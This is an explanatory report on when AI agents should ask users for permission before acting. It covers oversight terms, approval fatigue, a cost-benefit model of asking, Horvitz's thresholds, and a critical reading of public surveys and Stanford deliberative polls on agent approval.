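# AI agents that ask before acting: what the public wants, what asking costs, and how to design for recovery

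## What it means for an AI agent to ask before it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, buying things, deleting files or running commands on a computer. A chatbot that misreads a request gives the user a bad answer, but an agent that does so may buy them a non-refundable ticket. An agent's designer therefore has to decide when it should stop and ask a person for permission. Each stop gives the person a chance to catch a mistake but takes some of their time and attention.

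Suppose someone tells an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon, pay for it, and email the itinerary to three colleagues. The agent searches for flights, compares hotels, signs in to an airline's website, enters a name and passport number, pays by card, then writes and sends the email. It could stop to ask before any of these steps, but the consequences of a mistake vary widely. A bad search wastes a few seconds, while a payment spends money and the agent can't take back an email that the colleagues have already read.

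According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent by default asks before it opens a new website. It asks again before steps that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment, so permission to visit the airline's site does not cover buying the ticket. For email and other connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "always ask" through "allow read actions" and "allow low-risk actions" to "allow all actions". If a traveller chose "allow read actions", the agent could read emails about the conference without asking, but would still ask before sending the itinerary. According to *Safety and approvals*, from the French company Mistral, users of its agent can respond to each request by continuing once, allowing that function for the rest of the session, or declining.

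In a permission request, the agent stops and asks a person to allow or refuse a specific action. With a clarifying question, such as "aisle or window?", the agent instead asks for a fact it lacks. Per-action approval is a design in which a person must allow each action, or each action of a given kind, before it runs. A standing rule is an instruction set in advance for a whole category of actions, such as "never spend more than $200 a night".

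### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

People usually call the first of these arrangements a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and to machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model. These varied origins may be why writers now use the phrase for almost any arrangement that includes a person.

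Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the cases more cleanly, by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can stop, change or override it, which makes the person a switch. For the trip, a quick test is what happens if the traveller falls asleep. The agent waits to buy the ticket if the traveller is in the loop, but buys it anyway if the traveller is on the loop.

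Asking for approval and giving the person a chance to intervene can look nearly identical on a screen. Baum and Laux point to an older scale of automation on which the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves (level 5) or gives the human a limited time to veto it (level 6). "Shall I pay?" and "I will pay in sixty seconds unless you stop me" have opposite defaults, though the scale places them only one level of autonomy apart. The difference matters most when the person is busy. OpenAI's now-retired ChatGPT agent used both approaches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites.

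Someone can also review the agent's work afterwards, for example by reading its log and the card statement on Sunday evening. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, and they hold that it corrects the agent's future behaviour but leaves the past decision unchanged. That seems slightly too strict when an action can be undone. A traveller who finds the wrong hotel on Sunday and cancels it without charge has corrected this booking as well as the next one. They are right, though, that the distinction doesn't depend on elapsed time. If the agent holds its emails in a queue and the traveller checks them before any are sent, the check is still live, however late it comes. If the agent does something irreversible and only then asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) would call the exchange notification rather than control.

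Standing rules also count as asking before acting. Baum and Laux treat them as oversight in advance, in which the person decides which actions the agent may take, looks at how it behaves within those limits, and revises the limits.

Each arrangement has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and the one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. People watching an agent become less attentive over time. Reviewing aggregate results catches harm to individuals late. The book also calls approval of every action by a long-running agent "impossible by construction". This goes too far, because Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shipped with something close to it. By default, it asked before running commands or modifying files, though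 that doesn't show whether people did anything useful with the requests.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. This is partly a stipulation about the word "oversight", since they say they are proposing a vocabulary, not surveying how others use the terms. But however we define the word, we can learn from an approval button only who has to click, not whether that person uses judgement.

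### Wanting to be asked, checking, and preventing harm

People who argue about permission requests tend to mix up three questions: whether users want to be asked, whether they check when asked, and whether their checking prevents harm. A yes to one question is usually not evidence of a yes to another, though people often treat it that way.

The evidence that people want to be asked is fairly strong. In a survey described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if those systems were slower. This is a stated preference, though, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to express it.

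The evidence on whether users check is less encouraging. Before a usability test described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" simply to make the prompts go away. The sample was small, and participants were recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. On its own, that figure is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless, and Anthropic concedes that most of them probably were.

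Telling inattention from justified trust requires measuring reviewers' effort as well as their approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) does this for people who review code written by AI agents. Approvals rose over time while reviewers wrote 28% fewer inline comments, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose commenting fell most. The paper argues that if reviewers had only become more trusting, they would have approved more but inspected as closely as before. It favours habituation as the explanation, though it cannot rule out that some of the reduced effort was rational. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may write nothing.

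This decline is usually called approval fatigue. People who answer many permission requests pay less and less attention, and end up approving without checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. Some users go further and switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. For some of these users, the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

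A person who reads every request may still fail to prevent harm, because the request may leave out what matters. The same work on files gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the traveller might be asked to approve a $480 payment to an airline without being told that the flight leaves a day late. To find out how often checking works, researchers need cases where they already know which actions are bad, so that they can measure the catch rate, the share of those actions that the reviewer stops. Anthropic has measured it for users of Claude Code by inserting dangerous commands among ordinary ones.

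### When asking pays

A small calculation connects these questions. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the person catches the error when asked (the catch rate), L the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and c the burden of asking (the interruption, the reading and any delay).

If the agent does not ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the expected loss is c, which the person bears every time, plus p × (1 − d) × L from errors the person misses. Asking therefore lowers the expected loss when p × d × L is greater than c.

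Suppose there is a 1% chance the agent has picked the wrong flight, the mistake would cost $500, and asking costs $1 (about two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour). If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is $5.

| Catch rate (d) | Loss prevented by asking (p × d × L) | Cost of asking (c) | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | $4.00 | $1.00 | gain of $3.00 |
| 0.2 | $1.00 | $1.00 | break-even |
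| 0.1 | $0.50 | $1.00 | loss of $0.50 |

The agent, the flight and the question are the same in every row, and only the traveller's attention changes. In the last row, asking leaves the traveller worse off than not asking. The numbers are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

Being able to undo an action reduces L. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, or something close enough to it, with acceptable expense and effort. Reversibility comes in degrees, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests marking each permission request as easily undoable, hard to undo or irreversible. In the trip example, a hotel booking with free cancellation is easily undoable, a ticket with a change fee is hard to undo, and the email is irreversible once read. Suppose the airline lets the traveller cancel within a day, which lowers L to $20 in time and trouble.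 Even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors then prevents only $0.16 of expected loss, so a question that costs $1 is no longer worth asking.

That assumes the traveller notices the mistake before the deadline. If they notice only half the time, the average loss is half of $20 plus half of $500, or $260. A question with a catch rate of 0.8 then prevents $2.08 of loss and is again worth asking. An undo button therefore lowers L only to the extent that someone notices the mistake in time.

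The rule doesn't count the cost of wrongly refusing a correct action. If the traveller turns down 2% of good bookings, and each refusal costs $50 because the fare has gone up by the time they reconsider, that adds about $1 to the cost of each question. The rule also treats d as fixed, but approval fatigue implies that d falls as the agent asks more questions. Suppose the agent asks twenty questions during the trip, only the one about the payment matters, and the other nineteen lower the traveller's catch rate from 0.8 to 0.1. Those nineteen questions cost $19 directly and also cut the value of the payment question from $4 to $0.50.

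### Horvitz's version from 1999

The calculation goes back to Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, in which he considered when software should act, ask or do nothing. His test case at Microsoft Research was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

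In Horvitz's model, a program can act, ask, or do nothing. Each option has two possible outcomes, depending on whether the user has the goal that the action would serve, and Horvitz assigned each outcome a value between 0 and 1. An option's expected value is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability that the user has the goal. The program picks the option with the highest expected value.

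As an example with invented values, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants it and 0.8 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.6 if not. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. The 25% and 75% points are Horvitz's thresholds. If unwanted actions become easier to reverse, so that they are worth 0.4 instead of 0, the upper threshold drops to 50%, and the program acts between 50% and 75%, where it used to ask. Horvitz made the same point with a graph, and one of his design principles was to limit the harm from poor guesses.

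His model has no separate term for the chance that the user answers carelessly. It includes whatever the user does with the question in the value of asking. This hardly mattered for LookOut, since the worst likely result was an unwanted calendar window. The quality of the answer matters more when an agent has a credit card, so the rule above gives it a separate term, d.

Later researchers have extended the model in other ways. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, object that it covers single decisions, while an agent's steps depend on one another. If an agent planning a trip gets the dates wrong at the start, the flight, hotel and taxi will all be wrong too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) deals with clarifying questions, where the agent can also keep searching for the answer itself. In its worked example, the agent asks at once when the cost of a question is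 1.5 or less in the model's units, after three failed searches when the cost is 8, and after six when it is 60.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps Horvitz's weighing of values and assigns separate costs to interruption, questioning, privacy and the repair of wrong actions. But it does not allow authorisation to be treated as another cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. If the traveller has told the agent not to use the company card, the agent may not use it, even when the benefits of doing so exceed the costs.

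## A survey in which eight in ten preferred agents that ask

The finding that around eight in ten people prefer agents that ask comes from Global Dialogues, a series of international online surveys about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public opinion on AI and shares it with companies and policymakers, ran a round about every two months in 2025. The sixth surveyed 1,032 people in August 2025, according to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. That round focused on agents, and its results went to the organisers of a Stanford deliberative forum on the same subject.

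Most respondents preferred an agent that asks, even if it is slower, in high-stakes settings. The project's examples are handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics.

Among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents said automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important. Most held the companies that build AI primarily accountable, ahead of users and regulators, so they probably did not expect to pay for the refunds themselves.

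Most people would probably give these answers, since few would turn down human help or a free refund. The 94% also covers only people who use AI daily at work.

The project concludes that people may embrace agents "under recoverable conditions". That's plausible, but it goes a little beyond the reported results, which show only that people like both permission requests and refunds. The two are partly substitutes, because a guaranteed refund reduces the loss that a permission request could prevent. A traveller who knows that the agent's maker will pay for a wrong flight has less reason to check the booking. Researchers would have to offer people fewer requests in return for better refunds to learn whether they would accept that trade.

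### Who answered

*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a promotional case study from Prolific, describes how the company recruits the project's respondents. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region a share of the sample equal to its share of the world's population. If 8.5% of people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members, but where it has few, anyone from the region can join, first come, first served.

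Respondents then spend about half an hour on Remesh, an online platform that works in seven languages. They write answers in their own words and vote on other people's answers. The software uses the votes to rank the answers by how widely people agree with them. This process is closer to a large moderated discussion than to an ordinary poll. The project's account doesn't make clear whether the eight in ten chose from a fixed list or voted on a statement.

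Participants had already joined Prolific, a website for online studies. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024) quotes Prolific's explanation that most of its members arrive by word of mouth, including through social media. Regional quotas can ensure that enough people from South Asia take part, but not that they resemble their neighbours who have never heard of Prolific.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its samples in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In *How the World Lives with AI*, its report on the seven rounds of 2025, it refers to "a representative sample of the globe". When it published results from the ninth round, it said that the survey was not a nationally representative opinion poll, that participants were disproportionately urban and digitally engaged, and that 67% of them were under 35.

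Both descriptions could be true, because a sample could contain the right proportion of people from each part of the world without being a cross-section of any one country. But two-thirds of this sample are under 35, so it isn't a cross-section of the world's adults either.

The project has measured the mismatch itself. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, sort people into groups, such as Indian women in a certain age bracket, and compare each group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the world's population (q). The score is

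GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

where the sum runs over all the groups. A score of 1 means that the sample matches the population exactly. A score of 0.8 means that 20% of the sample would have to move to other groups to produce a match.

The sixth round scored 0.995 for representativeness by gender, 0.80 by continent and 0.59 by country. When Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together, it scored 0.34, which they rate as "poor". Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because there are 2,699 such groups and even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 people could score only 0.79. The World Values Survey, a much larger academic project, averages 0.20 on the same measure because each of its waves covers fewer countries. Still, the phrase "representative sample of the globe" describes the sixth round well by gender, tolerably by continent, and badly by country or smaller groups.

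This probably doesn't undermine the claim that a majority prefers to be asked. Hadfield and Konya estimate that reweighting the sixth round to match the world by country, gender and age would make it about as precise as a random sample of 202 people. At that size, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of 1,032, and either margin leaves the result well above 50%.

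The shortage of rural respondents is a more serious test. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the sixth round a score of 0.62 for the split between urban and rural residents. Since there are only two groups, this means that the urban share of the sample was 38 percentage points too high. About 55% of the world's people live in urban areas, so about 93% of the respondents must have been urban. If 80% of urban people prefer agents that ask, they would contribute 44 percentage points to a worldwide total (0.55 × 80). The total would then fall below half only if fewer than about 13% of rural people preferred such agents, which would be a remarkable difference from the urban figure.

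This calculation assumes that the urban respondents resemble other urban people, but they probably use AI more often. The project reports that a majority of respondents used AI tools every day. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 people in the United States in February 2026 and found that only about one in four adults used chatbots daily. The survey's margin of error was 1.6 points. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports daily AI use of 27% in a July 2026 survey. These comparisons are imperfect because both surveys cover a single country and "AI tools" may include more than chatbots. But both took place at least six months after the project's survey, when one would expect use to be higher.

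Having so many frequent users in the sample may have lowered the share who want agents to ask. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before and found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. If the same is true elsewhere, a sample with fewer frequent users would be more cautious, and more than eight in ten would want agents to ask.

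### How much slower, and for which tasks?

The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the sample, because the project's write-up reports the result without the question or the answer options. Anyone who wants to build on the eight-in-ten figure should first check the original wording in the Global Dialogues dataset, which the project publishes on GitHub.

A summary can easily change what a number means. Banks reports from earlier rounds that 58% of people trusted their chatbots and 30% trusted their elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives. These claims are different, because someone can trust both but trust the representative more, or distrust both but distrust the chatbot less. The second version looks like a loose retelling of the first, though the figures may come from different questions.

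As reported, the permission question also leaves out how much slower the agent would be and how often it would ask. Among the eight in ten, one respondent may have imagined a ten-second pause before a payment, and another an agent that waits overnight for an answer. Most people booking a trip to Lisbon would happily confirm one payment, but they might not want to answer twenty questions.

In terms of the earlier calculation, these respondents think the benefit of asking exceeds its cost, c, for whatever c they had in mind. A designer needs to know how large c can get before they change their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning respondents to be told that asking adds ten seconds, two minutes, or an hour. If support stayed near 80% at an hour, that would be striking. If it fell to 30% at two minutes, the headline figure would describe a preference that people hold only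 when asking adds almost no delay.

Speed counted for more in a question about community decisions from the ninth round of Global Dialogues. There, 33% of respondents preferred an AI that quickly applied existing rules over a longer in-person meeting. This suggests that a sizeable minority will give up some human involvement to avoid a specific and familiar kind of delay, although the question isn't comparable to letting an agent book a flight.

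Polls in which people favour slower AI development don't fill this gap, because they measure views on how fast companies should build more powerful systems. Someone can want that development to slow down and still resent an agent that takes five more minutes to book a hotel room.

The single figure of around eight in ten also covers money, medicine and family logistics, which people may see very differently. If one question covered all three, a respondent thinking mainly of a drug dose may have answered for the school run as well. If each had its own question, the single figure could hide large differences. To take invented numbers, 95% support for being asked about money, 90% for medicine and 55% for family logistics would average 80%. A designer who saw that breakdown would build a family calendar agent that asks much less often than a banking agent.

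Wheeler and colleagues' survey gives some reason to expect such differences. They wrote 45 tasks in nine areas, from travel booking to support for someone in emotional distress, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication, and less willing to hand over physical health, mental health and professional work. The sample was small, with about 58 people rating each task on average, and it did not represent the US population. But because everyone rated all nine areas, differences between the areas can't come simply from different kinds of people rating them.

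The same survey also shows that people can want both to delegate a task and to approve it, which an average "willingness to delegate" wouldn't reveal. In their written answers, people often wanted the AI to do most of the work while they kept the final decision. For example, someone may be happy to let an agent find flights, compare hotels and fill in every form, but still insist on making the payment themselves.

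### Does trust in institutions explain the demand for oversight?

*Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project's announcement of the sixth round, also addresses why some people want more oversight than others. It says that the amount people ask for "often correlates" with whether their society places more trust in institutions or in technology. Its main example is that respondents in Asia have relatively high trust in AI companies and lower trust in government, while the pattern is reversed in Europe.

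This hypothesis has little published support. The announcement gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't specify which kind of society wants more oversight. The results published later describe trust by region and show a strong desire for human oversight among respondents in Africa and the Middle East. But they don't break down the permission question by region, so readers can't use them to check the claim.

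Even the example is doubtful. The announcement describes Asia's 31.9% trust in AI companies as high, but the project's full-year report puts trust at about 34% overall, which would make Asia slightly below average. The two figures may come from different survey rounds or questions, in which case comparing them can't show whether trust in Asia is above or below average.

The claim would be hard to test with this survey even if all the numbers were public. Its 1,032 respondents are spread across about 60 countries, an average of about 17 per country, which is too few to estimate a country's demand for oversight. Grouping the countries into regions gives larger samples but very few data points. With five regions, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. Recruitment also differed between regions, with careful balancing in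 some and first come, first served in others. Some of the apparent differences between societies could therefore reflect who got to the survey first.

A pattern across societies also might not hold for the people within them. Europeans might, on average, trust institutions more and want more oversight, even if the individual Europeans who want the most oversight are those who trust institutions least. A company that set its agent's defaults by region based on this claim would be guessing.

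### Surveys about letting an agent buy something

Several American surveys cover a more specific question, whether people would let AI buy things for them. Practical Ecommerce reports figures from the polling company Ipsos and from Omnisend, which sells marketing software. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey from the marketing agency Croud, and Chain Store Age reports two from the logistics company Radial. Omnisend, Croud and Radial all do business with retailers, so they have some interest in how AI shopping is portrayed.

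| Survey | Respondents | What people said about AI and purchases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos, in Practical Ecommerce | 1,500 US adults, February 2026 | Would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval | 27% of those born 1997–2012; 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers |
| Omnisend, in Practical Ecommerce | US consumers | Fully comfortable with AI completing a transaction | 8% |
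| Croud, in ConsumerAffairs | More than 2,000 US consumers | Would let AI buy something without seeking approval for that transaction | 69% |
| Radial, in Chain Store Age | Consumers, in two surveys | Would require approval before any purchase | 53% |

These results seem to contradict each other. Croud's figure suggests that most Americans are happy for an agent to spend their money without asking, while Ipsos found that few people in any of the listed age groups would allow it.

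Most of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. Croud's respondents could say yes if there was anything they would let AI buy, and they trusted it most with routine purchases. They were also giving up approval only of the individual transaction, so they could still set a standing rule such as "reorder detergent when it runs out, but never spend more than $20". In the Ipsos question, the agent chose the product as well as paying for it, and the question didn't mention approval.

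Someone who would let an agent reorder detergent but wants to approve anything expensive or unfamiliar would say yes to Croud and could easily say no to Ipsos. In the Global Dialogues survey, the same person would prefer an agent that asks in high-stakes settings. These answers are consistent with one another. The surveys are therefore more useful for showing how much public caution depends on the purchase and on the limits people can set beforehand than for finding a single level of caution.

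The eight-in-ten figure probably also includes people who don't want an agent at all. In Radial's surveys, 34% of people would let an AI assistant act only if they approved each action, 23% wanted it only to make suggestions, and 21% didn't want it to act on their behalf at all. If a survey offers a choice between an agent that asks and a faster one that doesn't, people who want no agent will presumably choose the one that asks because they object to it less, and they will be counted as supporters of permission requests. Better requests won't satisfy them, and a designer who treats the eight-in-ten figure as the size of the market for agents that ask will overestimate it.

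In the Rutgers survey, 5,154 US adults answered questions about AI that makes decisions about people, and the results were weighted to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would let AI assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. This fits a general pattern of people wanting a human to make the final decision when the stakes are high. But here the human is an employer or a parole board. A job applicant who wants a person to review the AI's ranking wants protection from someone else's system, which is different from wanting their own assistant to check with them before it sends an email.

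Nearly everyone in these surveys was also predicting how they would feel about something they hadn't done. In Radial's surveys, 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but only 6% had ever placed one. The Collective Intelligence Project found that almost none of its respondents had delegated financial tasks to AI. People who have never used an agent can reasonably say they would want to be asked before it spends their money, but they are much less able to predict how they would feel about the fifteenth request in an afternoon, or whether they would still read it.

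## What people conclude after deliberating about AI agents

People who answer a survey about AI agents usually think about each question for a few seconds. Researchers can run a deliberative poll to find out whether people who have heard the arguments still want agents to ask before acting. The researchers survey a sample of the public, give everyone a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

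The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run several of these polls on AI, most of them in partnership with technology companies. The poll most relevant to permission was held in November 2025. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if they could approve the final step.

### How a deliberative poll works

A Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab report on another forum from the same month, about AI glasses, describes the procedure. The organisers choose a topic and write proposals for participants to rate, such as "Companies should decide how people can use AI glasses in public settings." They then recruit a sample that resembles the population. For its forums with Stanford, Meta uses polling firms to find participants and offers them equipment, an internet connection or childcare if they need it. Without this help,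 many parents of small children and people who are rarely online would probably be missing from the sample.

Participants fill in the first survey and receive briefing materials that give arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee has checked these materials. Participants then meet by video in groups of eight to ten. Software moderates the discussion by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet people to talk, stepping in when someone is uncivil, and moving the group through the agenda. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session that everyone attends. At the end, participants fill in the second survey.

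Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion. People might see a news story about an agent emptying someone's bank account, or think harder about a question the second time they see it. Some of the polls therefore include a control group, whose members fill in both surveys but don't deliberate. Suppose support for permission requests rises from 60% to 75% among participants and from 60% to 65% among controls. Then 5 points of the participants' rise would probably have happened anyway, and deliberation accounts for the other 10.

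The samples are small but look more like the general public than the Global Dialogues respondents do. Of the 319 Americans in the glasses forum, 24% lived in rural areas and 23% were 65 or older. About 58% spent no time using AI tools for work or school on a typical day.

Deliberation makes people somewhat better informed. The share of participants who could identify what it means for a language model to "hallucinate", or produce false output, rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew what kind of data these models use rose only from 12% to 13%. Stanford interprets this to mean that people learned definitions without necessarily learning how AI works.

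### Approval as a condition for handing over risky tasks

Stanford convened the Industry-Wide Forum, a poll on AI agents, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as having to get approval before finalising an action.

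Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the result in nearly the same way, saying people were "more open to agent autonomy" if they had such safeguards. It also gives an example of low-risk use, reporting that participants supported using agents to automate repetitive tasks.

The prospect of approving an action made people in the forum willing to let agents do more. The survey result that around eight in ten people prefer agents that ask therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people want agents to do less. A traveller who would never let an agent move money on its own may be happy for it to find the invoice, fill in the bank details and prepare the transfer, as long as they can approve the payment before it is sent. Permission requests slow down each task, but they may also lead people to hand over tasks they would otherwise do themselves.

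Neither summary shows that people changed their minds. Both compare an agent that has safeguards with one that doesn't, but measuring the effect of deliberation requires comparing the first survey with the second. Participants might have been just as open to supervised agents before they discussed anything. Neither summary gives ratings from before and after, or separate ratings for the two countries, so readers who want to know how far opinion moved will need the figures from Stanford's full results report. If the 503 participants were split evenly between the two countries, each national sample has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so a small difference between Americans and Indians would mean little.

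The summaries also group approval with privacy protection. Some participants may have cared mainly about who would see their medical records, which a confirmation button doesn't control. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers could describe the same banking agent to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that it asks before paying.

Participants supported approval "before finalizing an action," which could mean a single question at the end of a task. Their support is weak evidence that they would support an agent that asks at every step.

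If approval encourages people to delegate, it matters a great deal whether approval works. The earlier calculation assumed a 1% chance of a mistake, a loss of $500 and a cost of $1 to answer the request. Someone who makes all their own payments loses nothing to agent errors. Suppose the approval step persuades them to hand over 100 payments.

| Catch rate | Losses from missed errors | Cost of answering | Total per payment |
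| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | $100 | $100 | $2 |
| 0.2 | $400 | $100 | $5 |

Delegating payments benefits an attentive person if the agent saves them more than $2 worth of effort on each payment, and an inattentive person if it saves them more than $5. An inattentive person who delegates because they expect to catch most errors at the approval step, but then catches only a fifth of them, has taken a risk they would have declined had they known. These thresholds ignore the errors people make when they pay bills themselves, and including those errors would make delegating look better. Participants' openness to delegation is therefore good for companies that sell agents, but it is good for the people who use them only if the agents save enough effort to justify the risk.

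In the announcement of the 2025 results, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, promised another forum later in 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. The results of that forum don't appear to be out. The list of forums that Meta updated in June 2026 doesn't include it, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page for a symposium held that July, lists only the 2025 event. A seminar notice in Stanford FSI's *Information Technology* mentions a "2026" Industry-Wide Forum, but it links to the results from November 2025, so this is almost certainly the 2025 forum with the wrong year.

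### Asked once, or given a choice each time?

An earlier forum covered in more detail how people want agents to ask before acting. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford brought together nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss how agents should interact with users. Another 1,033 people served as controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The lab recruited each country's sample separately and treats the event as five independent deliberations.

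Participants rated nineteen proposals, several of which concerned whether an agent should remember a user's past actions and preferences. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that people preferred making an active choice about memory over having it switched on by default or being asked only once.

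That is some evidence against asking for consent only at installation, the approach that interrupts users least. It doesn't show that people want to be asked every time. An "active choice" could mean a prompt before each new memory, but it could also mean a switch that users can flip whenever they like, which would rarely interrupt them. Participants also liked being reminded that the agent could personalise their experience, which suggests a middle option where the setting persists and the agent mentions it occasionally.

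Participants wanted more than a one-time question about memory, even though a person can usually delete a remembered preference, such as one for aisle seats, and it does little harm before then. One might expect them to want at least as much say over a bank transfer, but the forum didn't test that.

They were clearer about questions of fact, preferring proposals in which the AI asked clarifying questions before it produced anything. The Industry-Wide Forum found something similar a year later. Participants in both the United States and India wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but according to Meta they wanted to provide this information themselves rather than have the agent guess it from their location or language. People may like such questions partly because the answers obviously improve the result. Asking whether a dinner guest eats meat helps an agent plan a better dinner, while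 asking "may I proceed?" has no visible benefit unless the agent was about to make a mistake.

After deliberation, fewer participants agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. They were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks on its own if they couldn't see what it was doing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that they supported agents remembering earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls. Many participants might therefore have valued a clear account of what the agent was doing as much as another request for permission.

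### Being asked and being in charge

Among these polls, only the forum on AI glasses has published results for a question that mentions a drawback of asking. The glasses can record what the wearer sees, and participants considered three ways to decide when to record. Stanford reports these results for the 319 American participants. The last two columns leave out people who gave no opinion.

| When the glasses should record | Support before | Support after | Before, of those with an opinion | After, of those with an opinion |
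| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They decide on their own | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21% | 17% |
| They decide what to record, but interrupt the wearer to ask first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 49% | 48% |
| Only when the wearer directs them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81% | 87% |

Discussion barely changed participants' average rating of glasses that ask, which moved from 5.57 to 5.61 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 10. Support rose by almost 5 percentage points, but opposition rose too, because the share of participants with no opinion fell from 15% to 4% and those who formed one split much as everyone else had. Anyone reading a deliberative poll should check for this effect, since a briefing almost always reduces the number of people who don't know.

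Opinions of the other two proposals did change. The average rating for glasses that record only on command rose from 7.9 to 8.6, and opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%.

Fewer than half of the participants wanted glasses that interrupt them for permission, while eight in ten respondents to the Global Dialogues survey preferred agents that ask. The two questions differ in many ways. For example, recording strangers raises worries that booking a hotel doesn't.

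One is the word "interrupt", which made it clear that people would be bothered, whereas a phrase like "even if it is slower" leaves the nuisance vague. The other is that participants could also rate a version in which the wearer starts every recording, so the glasses never need to ask. Most people liked that version far better. They seem to want control, and being asked is only one way to have it, perhaps a second-best one. A traveller who says "book the 9:40 flight if it's under $300" has directed the agent in the same way, and may find a request to confirm that booking a nuisance.

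Participants then considered a world ten years from now in which AI glasses are common. Support for glasses that ask fell from 46.9% to 40.5% during the deliberation, although the drop in the average rating was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.08). The drop may be due to chance, or people may expect far more interruptions once everyone records all day.

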